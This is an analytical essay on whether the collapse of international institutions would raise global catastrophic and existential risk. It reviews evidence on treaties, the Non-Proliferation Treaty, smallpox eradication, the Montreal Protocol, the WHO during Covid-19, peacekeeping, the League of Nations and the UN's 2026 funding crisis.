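A hazard can damage cooperation too. Stauffer and colleagues based their briefing on 254 responses to an expert survey about which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They identified ten, including deadly pandemics and international armed conflict, and listed the erosion of trust and cooperation among the features that such hazards share. If they are right, a catastrophe could weaken defences against the next one, making c, g and e in the formula all higher the second time. This claim rests on expert judgement, because nobody has observed a sequence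 of global catastrophes.

The 1930s are the closest historical precedent for failures in several fields at once. Trade cooperation, naval arms limits and the League of Nations' security system all broke down before a war that killed about 3 per cent of the world's population. Humanity recovered, and the survivors built stronger institutions. It is also hard to separate the effect of the institutional failures from the aims of the governments that wanted them.

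### Three routes from great-power conflict

Conflict between the most powerful states could set off several of these mechanisms at once. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare describes three ways such conflict could cause lasting damage.

International tension can raise other dangers even without a war. Rivals may race to build new weapons, cooperate less on pandemics and climate change, or neglect safety to develop AI faster. A war could also cause an existential catastrophe directly if countries used nuclear, biological or future weapons on an unprecedented scale. A smaller war could change which states and values dominate afterwards. An authoritarian victor might use digital surveillance to make its power permanent, which would be a form of lock-in. The change could also be good, as when the Second World War led to a wave of democratisation and new international institutions.

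Clare puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. To estimate how bad such a war could be, he considers a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, based on battle deaths in wars since 1816. Under this model, any war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, so fifty wars in a century would imply a risk of about 1.5 per cent (50 ÷ 3,300).

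Clare thinks this estimate is too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than any on record, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone was dead. But the data leave out civilian deaths, and that omission would push the estimate down.

He also adds up the risks from conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and other future weapons. He assumes about 0.005 per cent this century for each, which gives a total of 0.025 per cent. His final range is 0.025 to 1 per cent for an extinction-level war, and 0.05 to 2 per cent when he includes wars that damage humanity's long-term prospects in other ways. In both ranges the top figure is 40 times the bottom one, so they are best read as showing how uncertain the estimate is.

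Both ranges cover only the harm that a war itself causes. They leave out the effect of tension on other dangers, which is where international institutions matter most directly, so there is no figure for the route closest to governance collapse.

Clare's account also leaves cause and effect unclear, because rivalry between great powers can both wreck a treaty and start an arms build-up. If so, the build-up might have happened even with the treaty in place, and saving the treaty might achieve less than the sequence of events suggests. To show that institutional breakdown adds risk of its own, researchers would have to compare equally intense rivalries with and without working institutions.

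### Weaknesses in the global system

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance of failure at each layer as given, whereas Arnscheidt and colleagues try to explain what drives such failures. They study the "global system", the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations on which most people depend. They trace catastrophic risk to hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk, all of which can arise within this system.

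Many hazards exist because someone gains from creating them. Companies sell fossil fuels because it is profitable, and governments keep nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons make them safer. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that these incentives persist partly because national and international institutions have not removed them. That failure already exists, but governance collapse would make the incentives even harder to remove through regulation.

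They attribute growing vulnerability to closer connections between countries, less diversity and greater dependence on advanced technology. They illustrate the effect of connections with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does, they all fall. Similarly, trade can make up for a poor harvest in one country but also spread the effects of a much larger failure. Less diversity, such as relying on a few crops for most of the world's food, leaves fewer ways to adapt to a surprise.

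In amplification, the system turns a small shock into a large one. The container ship *Ever Given* cost billions of dollars in lost trade when it blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. In a global catastrophe, the secondary effects could include famine, mass displacement and war. International institutions may dampen these effects by coordinating relief, but they may also help create the connections that spread shocks.

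Latent risk is a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. Suppose several countries cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If they suddenly stop, the warming that the particles masked will return very quickly. The programme would need a dependable operator for decades, so the collapse of the institution in charge could itself trigger a climate disaster. The physics of this rebound is well understood, but no such programme exists.

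Arnscheidt and colleagues describe their framework as an incomplete causal model. It doesn't assign probabilities, and they acknowledge that talk of a single global system can hide the role of particular states and companies. They also doubt that more central control is always the solution, because a new institution becomes part of the system it is meant to manage and may make things worse. The framework is therefore more useful for finding possible paths to catastrophe than for showing that governance collapse would lead to one.

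### Where most chains stop

The evidence becomes weaker towards the end of each chain. There is historical evidence for the early steps, since states have built up huge arsenals, secretly broken treaties and kept food from their neighbours, but claims about extinction rely on models and judgement.

The difference in scale is also very large. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of the world's population, according to Stauffer and colleagues. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10 per cent, about 100 times as many. Extinction would require ten times as many deaths as that, and the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. They might include isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in shelters with years of stored food.

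If the breakdown of institutions led to nuclear war, the result could be catastrophic without causing human extinction. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause crops to fail for years, which is known as nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites one estimate that over five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Another research team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even under the higher estimate, around three billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expect it to severely damage humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

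They also know of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed perhaps 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but some people survived. Several threats together are more dangerous, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still call total extinction "a very high bar" for them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how a hazard could cause human extinction. To kill everyone directly, it must be present everywhere, travel with people wherever they go, or involve someone who deliberately hunts down survivors. Otherwise, it must ruin the environment or remove an ability that humanity needs for long-term survival. Governance collapse by itself does none of the first three things. It could contribute to the loss of an essential ability, such as industrial production or organised defence against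 new threats, but extinction by that path might take hundreds or thousands of years, during which survivors would have time to recover.

Recovery might still fail. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that most of the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone, which could make a second industrial revolution harder. But survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities. How likely a permanent collapse would be is an open question.

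New technology could create hazards that get past all three layers more easily. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. They think such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and they warn of widespread lethal infection. Response and resilience might then offer little protection, leaving safety almost entirely dependent on prevention. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises the same concern about any technology so destructive that civilisation could survive it only with much stronger governance.

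ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite researchers who consider the chance of extinction from engineered organisms "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as one in 30 over the next century. Both estimates are subjective judgements about organisms that nobody has yet made. If someone could make them, a research ban would be a weakest-member protection, because a single laboratory outside the agreement could defeat it.

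## Do international institutions reduce catastrophic danger in practice?

The breakdown of international institutions can raise the risk of catastrophe only if those institutions now reduce it. Some clearly have reduced particular dangers, but treaties in general have performed poorly when their effects were measured, and evidence is scarcest for the largest disasters.

### What treaties achieve on average

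The broadest test is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law at York University in Toronto, and colleagues. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies statistically. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier says the analysis covered 53 treaties.

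The studies measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

The standard error is the amount by which the estimate would typically vary by chance. A Z far from zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. A small effect measured precisely can have the same Z as a large one measured roughly.

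Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

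The team also compared treaties by whether they had complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. The team had already planned to compare fields and enforcement mechanisms when it wrote the protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely to have chosen these comparisons because the results looked striking.

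The result for oversight is awkward for supporters of arms control, who put much of their trust in inspections. But it combines very different kinds of oversight, from committees that read governments' reports on human rights to inspectors who take samples at uranium plants.

Treaties with fewer members seemed to work better. Effects were largest around signing, smaller after ratification and absent when the treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiation and social pressure may matter more than the law that follows. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

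The study analysed 53 treaties, the ones other researchers had chosen to measure, but news coverage sometimes exaggerates its scope. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist. The review also left out bilateral agreements, including New START and most other nuclear arms limits between Washington and Moscow. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies.

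The method is least suitable for treaties meant to prevent rare disasters. A treaty that prevents a single nuclear war in a century produces almost no data, while one on child labour produces new data every year. An average can also mislead when a few treaties matter far more than the rest. If 52 treaties achieved nothing and one prevented a nuclear war, the average would look poor even though the set was well worth having.

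### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke, and nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, may explain some of the difference, but the timing alone doesn't show that it does.

However, a forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and Brookings (2016) found flaws in the methods and theories behind past nuclear projections. Other forces also kept down the number of nuclear-armed states. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, to give up their weapons programmes. It would have had reasons to do so without any treaty.

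The think tank CSIS reviewed 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found that members of the treaty were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty is that countries choose whether to join. One government may join because it never wanted a bomb. Another may want one but join under pressure from allies, then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. Both appear in the data as members without weapons, although the treaty changed only the second government's behaviour. Governments that want a bomb also have strong reasons to hide their intentions, so researchers cannot rely on what they say.

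Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to address this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with otherwise similar non-members. The estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, and notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But secret intentions could be such a factor, so CSIS suspects that statistics may never settle the question.

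The record of nuclear inspectors gives more direct evidence, which CSIS weighs in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Their worst failure was missing a secret Iraqi nuclear programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had mainly checked countries' accounts of their declared sites, but it then began to look for undeclared sites too. An additional agreement, approved in 1997 and since adopted by 133 countries, gave inspectors wider access. Inspectors still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. But from 2003 they described Iran's secret nuclear work in detail, and they had already caught North Korea's false accounts.

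No country has built a nuclear weapon while it was under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, three years before its first test. This suggests that its leaders saw inspections as an obstacle, but it also shows how easily a determined government can escape them by leaving. Iran may also leave. In November 2026, its Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called for a review of whether to do so, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026).

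On balance, the treaty has probably made it harder to build nuclear weapons in secret and easier to stop states from building them. Any estimate of how many more states would have nuclear weapons without it is a guess.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted an eradication plan in 1959 but gave it little money. In 1967 the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million.

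That year the WHO began a new campaign with its own budget. Its teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, instead of trying to reach whole populations. Within about eleven years they had ended natural transmission everywhere. The campaign cost around $300 million, and the affected countries paid about two-thirds of it.

The smallpox campaign's slow years after 1959 serve as a rough control, because the organisation and goal were the same as in the later years but the money and method were different. Better needles and a vaccine that survived tropical heat also helped, so the campaign doesn't deserve all the credit. If smallpox had gone on killing 2 million people a year from 1980, it would have killed over 90 million by now. The number of lives saved is probably lower, because many poor countries would have reduced the disease on their own as their health services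 improved.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best example of a treaty that averted global damage. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported severe thinning over Antarctica. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), NASA confirmed the finding from old satellite data that its software had flagged as errors. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

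Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, assuming that CFC production would keep growing by 3 per cent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065.

That scenario assumes that no country would have acted alone, but some already had. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) argued that countries would have made most of the first cuts in the late 1980s voluntarily. This is plausible for the early cuts by rich countries, but it explains less well why more than a hundred poorer countries gave up a cheap and useful group of chemicals.

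We can't infer from past success how much danger would return if the institutions collapsed now. Smallpox would not reappear in nature if the WHO closed, and factories that have replaced CFCs with substitutes have little reason to switch back. Some monitoring is still useful, though. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the discovery.

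### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, contrast it with the Chemical Weapons Convention. When they surveyed the treaties in 2019, the body that oversees the chemical treaty had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year, while the biological treaty had a support unit of three people.

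The secret Soviet programme expanded despite this ban. From 1973 a nominally civilian network called Biopreparat provided cover for much of the work, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

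The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before the Biological Weapons Convention and would probably have continued without it. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so the convention did not cause it to disarm. The convention may have discouraged smaller states from starting programmes, but there is no reliable count of the governments that considered doing so.

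The chemical weapons treaty suggests that inspections might help control dangerous weapons. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so inspections work better on declared stocks than on hidden ones. Biological weapons would be even harder to control, because a laboratory can regrow a pathogen from a tiny sample and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants.

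Soviet scientists also prepared smallpox as a weapon. Countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease was gone, which left each new generation without immunity. The success of the WHO's eradication campaign therefore increased the damage that violating the weapons ban could do.

### The WHO and Covid-19

The WHO's members must report outbreaks that could spread internationally, but the organisation cannot punish those that don't. Its staff noticed reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and its director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO members concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come by 22 January. If infections were doubling every five days, they would have tripled in those eight days.

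However, an earlier declaration might have changed little. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited even after the WHO had declared an emergency. Taiwan, which is kept out of the WHO by China's objections, acted early and recorded only seven deaths from the disease in 2020. For countries with good health systems, their own governments' decisions probably mattered more than anything the WHO did.

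Poorer countries depended more on international help, and much of it arrived late. COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme that the WHO led with two partners, aimed to provide enough vaccine for 20 per cent of each country's people by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid-19 deaths worldwide in the first year of vaccination. They also estimated that reaching the COVAX target everywhere would have prevented 45 per cent of the deaths in low-income countries.

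The shortfall was unsurprising, since Rhodes and Kemp had pointed out in 2019 that states tend to protect their own populations first, as they did in the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites Hoffman and colleagues' results to cast doubt on any vaccine treaty without enforcement, but still calls such a treaty essential.

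Without the WHO, countries would probably have learned about COVID-19 at around the same time, since Chinese doctors and scientists were already sharing information informally. But they would have lacked a common source of guidance and test designs, and COVAX might never have existed. The pandemic is therefore some evidence that the WHO helps countries with few resources, and strong evidence that it cannot make powerful governments act.

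### Peacekeepers and shared memberships

The statistical evidence for peacekeeping is much better. Fortna (2008), in *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, studied civil wars that had paused or ended, and found that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2014) studied African civil wars between 1992 and 2011. In their model, deploying 10,000 UN troops reduced battle deaths by over 70 per cent compared with deploying none.

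Selection is a problem here too, but it may work in the opposite direction. The UN tends to send peacekeepers to difficult conflicts, which makes their record look worse than it should. But it usually needs the consent of the warring sides, who may give it only when they are ready for peace. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008) matched similar conflicts to reduce this bias and found that UN missions help keep the peace after a war. They found no evidence that missions shorten wars already under way.

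These results come from civil wars, mostly in weak states. Peacekeepers could not separate American and Russian forces, and either country could veto a mission in the Security Council. Peacekeeping reduces existential risk at most indirectly, for example by keeping a local war from drawing in nuclear powers.

Researchers have also tested whether states that belong to more of the same organisations fight less. For every pair of states in every year, they count the organisations to which both belong and compare that number with the pair's record of military disputes. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998) found that pairs with more shared memberships had fewer disputes between 1950 and 1985, even after allowing for democracy and trade.

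Later work made the result look less general. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004) found that most organisations had little effect, and that the exceptions had security mandates and well-developed institutions. Friendly states also join more organisations together, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the friendship. Most of the disputes in these studies were threats or minor clashes. Wars between great powers are too rare for the same method to show whether membership prevents them.

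### Are institutions a cause or a symptom?

Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, explain all these patterns by the distribution of power among states. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect that distribution and have "no independent effect on state behavior". In their view, strong states create institutions to serve their own interests, follow the rules that suit them and ignore the rest.

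Mearsheimer gave two reasons why cooperation is difficult. States fear that others will cheat, and in military matters a single deception can be fatal. They also worry about relative gains, so a state may refuse a deal that makes both sides richer because its rival would gain more and could turn the difference into weapons. Mearsheimer thought that institutionalists, who believe that institutions can change how states behave, had dealt only with cheating. In his view, the balance of power between the superpowers kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and NATO was a product of that balance.

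Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that power and interests shape institutions, but asked why governments would spend so much money and effort on bodies that made no difference. They argued that institutions give states information about each other, make agreements easier to reach and make promises more credible. Information can also ease fears about relative gains, because a state that can see how the benefits are divided may be able to negotiate a fairer split.

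The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits parts of both arguments. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, points out that the treaty keeps the number of nuclear powers small and helps them retain influence over their allies. The superpowers also restrained those allies, as a realist would expect. When the superpowers could not agree, as with the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, no institution emerged.

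But the treaty outlasted the rivalry that produced it. CSIS notes that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The inspectors also supplied information that even powerful states had lacked, as in Iran. A realist could answer that governments act on such information only when they already want to.

If Mearsheimer is right, rescuing institutions would do little good, because the danger comes from the shift in power that brings them down. But Keohane and Martin's view implies that collapse could leave states without the means to cooperate even when they still want to. The evidence supports a mixture of the two views. Institutions seem to work best when powerful states want roughly the same thing but don't trust each other to do their part, and they are weakest when those states are in open conflict.

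### Hazards with rules and hazards without

An institution can reduce only the dangers it covers. In a 2019 survey commissioned by the Global Challenges Foundation, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the rules and organisations for each major catastrophic hazard and looked for gaps.

| Hazard | What they found | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, and inspections of civilian plants | Arsenals still large enough for nuclear winter |
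| Biological weapons and pandemics | Broad coverage by treaties and health bodies | No inspections for weapons, and weak national preparation |
| Climate change | A UN convention and the Paris Agreement | Weak compliance, and no plan for abrupt changes |
| Asteroid impact | Good monitoring and warning | Little preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists | No responsible global body, and patchy monitoring |
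| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding rules |
| Advanced AI | Work by companies and experts | No direct rules in international law |

The entry for AI describes 2019, before governments began to make rules for the most capable systems. The older gaps still show, for example, that coverage does not follow the size of the danger. Rhodes and Kemp put super-volcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one every several hundred thousand years, yet there is far less governance for volcanoes. This may be partly because people can deflect an asteroid but cannot prevent an eruption.

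Rules also do not guarantee results. Climate change has one of the most developed systems of international rules, but Rhodes and Kemp judged that it had failed to turn the world away from dangerous warming. They did consider the protection of the ozone layer effective.

Most of the rules they found concern prevention. After a nuclear war, volcanic eruption or asteroid impact, the response would fall to general relief bodies, which have mainly prepared for ordinary natural disasters. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, prevention has some international support, but response and resilience to a global disaster have very little.

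The damage from a collapse of global governance would be limited by how little governance exists for some hazards. The world would lose more protection against nuclear weapons and disease, where institutions already reduce the danger, than against geoengineering or volcanic eruptions, where few institutions exist. Collapse could still matter for these neglected hazards if it removed the chance of writing rules later.

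### Why the effect on existential risk cannot be measured

Even excellent data on wars and epidemics would not reveal how much institutions reduce existential risk, because the event in question has never happened. Nuclear war shows the difficulty. If the yearly risk is r, and each year is independent, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is

(1 − r)^81.

The quiet years since 1945 are compatible with a very wide range of yearly risks. The chance of a quiet period this long is 92 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent only when the yearly risk reaches about 3.6 per cent.

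The 81 quiet years are even less useful for judging institutions. Suppose the yearly risk would be 0.2 per cent without institutions. The chance of 81 quiet years is then 92 per cent if institutions halve that risk and 85 per cent if they have no effect. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that institutions halve the risk at only 52 per cent.

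It is even harder to measure whether institutions reduce the risk of human extinction. Nobody would survive to record an extinction, so researchers will always find that none has occurred, however high the risk was. There is also no second world without institutions to compare ours with.

Researchers have to study earlier steps instead, such as how many states seek nuclear weapons or how quickly governments report an outbreak. It is hard to estimate existential risk from those results. Fuhrmann and Lupu found a nearly sixfold difference in the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but a country that pursues them may never succeed, a new nuclear state may never use them, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The treaty could have prevented several weapons programmes but barely changed the risk of extinction, unless one of the countries it stopped would have started a much larger war.

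## How do international institutions fail, and what state are they in now?

International institutions can reduce danger only while they work, and many have not lasted.

### How often organisations end

States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. The count covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It excludes treaties without an organisation, such as New START, and bodies that another organisation set up, such as UNICEF. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within twenty years.

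Successors took over from 61 of the 218 organisations that ended, and another 40 merged into other bodies, so the work did not always stop. Members dissolved 58, another 48 lapsed through inactivity, and four expired with their founding treaties. Only about a fifth of all the organisations founded since 1815 ended without a formal successor or a merger.

International organisations tend to end in waves. In the 1910s, 19 per cent of existing organisations ended, as did 25 per cent in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The share was only 5 per cent in the 1980s but rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. At the rates of the 1930s and 1940s, an organisation working in 1930 had about an even chance of lasting until 1950 (0.75 × 0.71 ≈ 0.53). The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who compiled these records, concludes in *What Kills International Organizations?*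 that outside shocks are a leading cause of these endings.

She also used survival analysis, which estimates how features such as an organisation's size or purpose affect its risk of ending at any given time. European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical bodies lasted best, while security organisations were the most likely to disappear without a successor. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 31 outlasted the First World War and its aftermath, and 14 were still working a century later, including the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874.

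Organisations with more members also lasted longer, but size may be partly a result of success, because states like to join organisations that work. The finding on security is more troubling, because a war is likely to end the organisations that were meant to prevent it, even if others, such as the postal system, survive.

These averages exaggerate the danger to an organisation like the UN. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations end at much lower rates than minor ones, and identifies 21 major ones that have ended since 1815. Organisations can also survive departures. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of an organisation ending rises with the share of members that leave, but that the exit of a region's dominant state is associated with survival. Many of these states later return, often after reforms. However,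 the data end in 2015, and no regional organisation has ever depended on its dominant state for funding as heavily across so many fields as the UN depends on the United States.

### Organisations that meet but achieve little

An organisation can also keep its offices after losing its purpose. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members, using records from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook showed it was inactive.

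For the active ones, she estimated how much their members should trade with each other, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language, border or colonial history. She then calculated

actual trade − predicted trade.

Gray counted an organisation as alive if the result was zero or more, and as a "zombie" if it was negative, because it still met but its members traded less than expected. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. These shares combine observations from many years, so one organisation can appear in all three groups.

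Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and let them make decisions. She roughly measured how attractive a posting was by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for living in difficult cities. The Caribbean Community, for instance, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively well off. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the region, crime rose, and the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts.

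Trade is a crude measure because it depends on many things a secretariat cannot control. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became one of Africa's most effective peacekeeping organisations. The proportions may also differ for bodies that inspect reactors or track diseases. Even so, Gray's results show that counting organisations, or treaties in force, overstates how much governments cooperate. For catastrophic risk, a zombie organisation may be worse than an obvious gap, because governments may rely on it for warnings or inspections that it does not provide.

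Zombie organisations can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped holding summits in 1994, but Gray counted it as alive again by 2013. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, she recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary lull from lasting decline. In *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), she argues that the setbacks of recent years look less extraordinary when viewed over organisations' whole life spans.

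### How the League of Nations lost its authority

The League of Nations began without the United States because the Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty that contained the League's founding Covenant. The League still settled several disputes between smaller states, including a border clash between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. But its most important decisions had to be unanimous, and it had no forces of its own.

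The League of Nations suffered its first serious defeat in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, which the Japanese army began to occupy in September 1931. The League sent a commission of inquiry, which took about a year to report. In February 1933 the Assembly endorsed the commission's findings against Japan by 42 votes to 1, and Japan announced its withdrawal from the League the following month. The League had established what happened, but no major power was willing to force Japan out of Manchuria. That October, Germany left both the League and its disarmament conference.

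The League of Nations' decisive failure was over Ethiopia. Italy invaded in October 1935, and within weeks most members had agreed on economic sanctions. The sanctions left out oil, which the Italian army needed most, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly drew up a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions that July.

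Governments then began to settle their main disputes outside the League. In 1938 Britain, France, Germany and Italy decided the fate of Czechoslovakia's borderlands in Munich. The League's last important political act came in December 1939, after the Second World War had started, when it expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

The League went from its first major defeat to irrelevance in about eight years. Each failure gave governments less reason to take risks to uphold its rules. The rules were part of the problem, but even a better-designed League would have faced a conflict of interests, because Britain and France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany.

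Some of the League of Nations' technical work outlasted its political role. In 1940 a group of League economists moved to Princeton, New Jersey, and the International Labour Organization, a partner body that sets standards for working conditions, moved to Montreal. Both kept working through the war.

### The price of rebuilding

Governments planned the League's replacement during the Second World War. Twenty-six allied states signed the Declaration by United Nations on 1 January 1942. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials worked out the new organization's main structure in Washington in 1944, and 50 states signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The Charter came into force that October.

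The UN's founders tried to correct the League's faults by giving the new Security Council the power to order sanctions or military action without unanimous support. But they also gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China a veto, because the great powers would not have joined without one. As a result, all the great powers belonged to the UN, but it could not act against any of them.

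The rebuilding after the Second World War is the best evidence that people can replace a broken global order quickly, but it took a war that killed more than 60 million people. Conditions afterwards were unusually favourable. The victors agreed on who had won, the American economy was intact and could pay for much of the new system, and the League's experts passed on their experience. A nuclear war might leave none of these advantages. The delegates in San Francisco signed the Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and nobody has yet had to rebuild a global order after a war between nuclear powers.

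Governments can also create strong institutions without a war. After the Cold War, they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995 and the chemical weapons inspectorate in 1997. Both added to a system that already worked, at a time when relations between the main powers were unusually good.

### American withdrawal and the UN's finances

The United States pays the largest share of UN dues, at 22 per cent of the regular budget and about 26 per cent of the peacekeeping budget. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to leave the World Health Organization, and in February he did the same for the UN Human Rights Council and the agency for Palestinian refugees. In January 2026 he told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. The UN climate convention is among them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations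 Issues* (2026). Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the United States also planned to leave UNESCO by the end of 2026.

The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, and in early 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The United States then paid $160 million in February. On 4 August the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and another $125 million for peacekeeping, according to Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). The $725 million arrived in mid-September, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026).

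This is just under a year of American dues to the regular budget. It hardly changed the total debt, because unpaid peacekeeping bills grew by almost as much. The April figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

| US debt to the UN | 30 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $2.04 billion | $1.31 billion |
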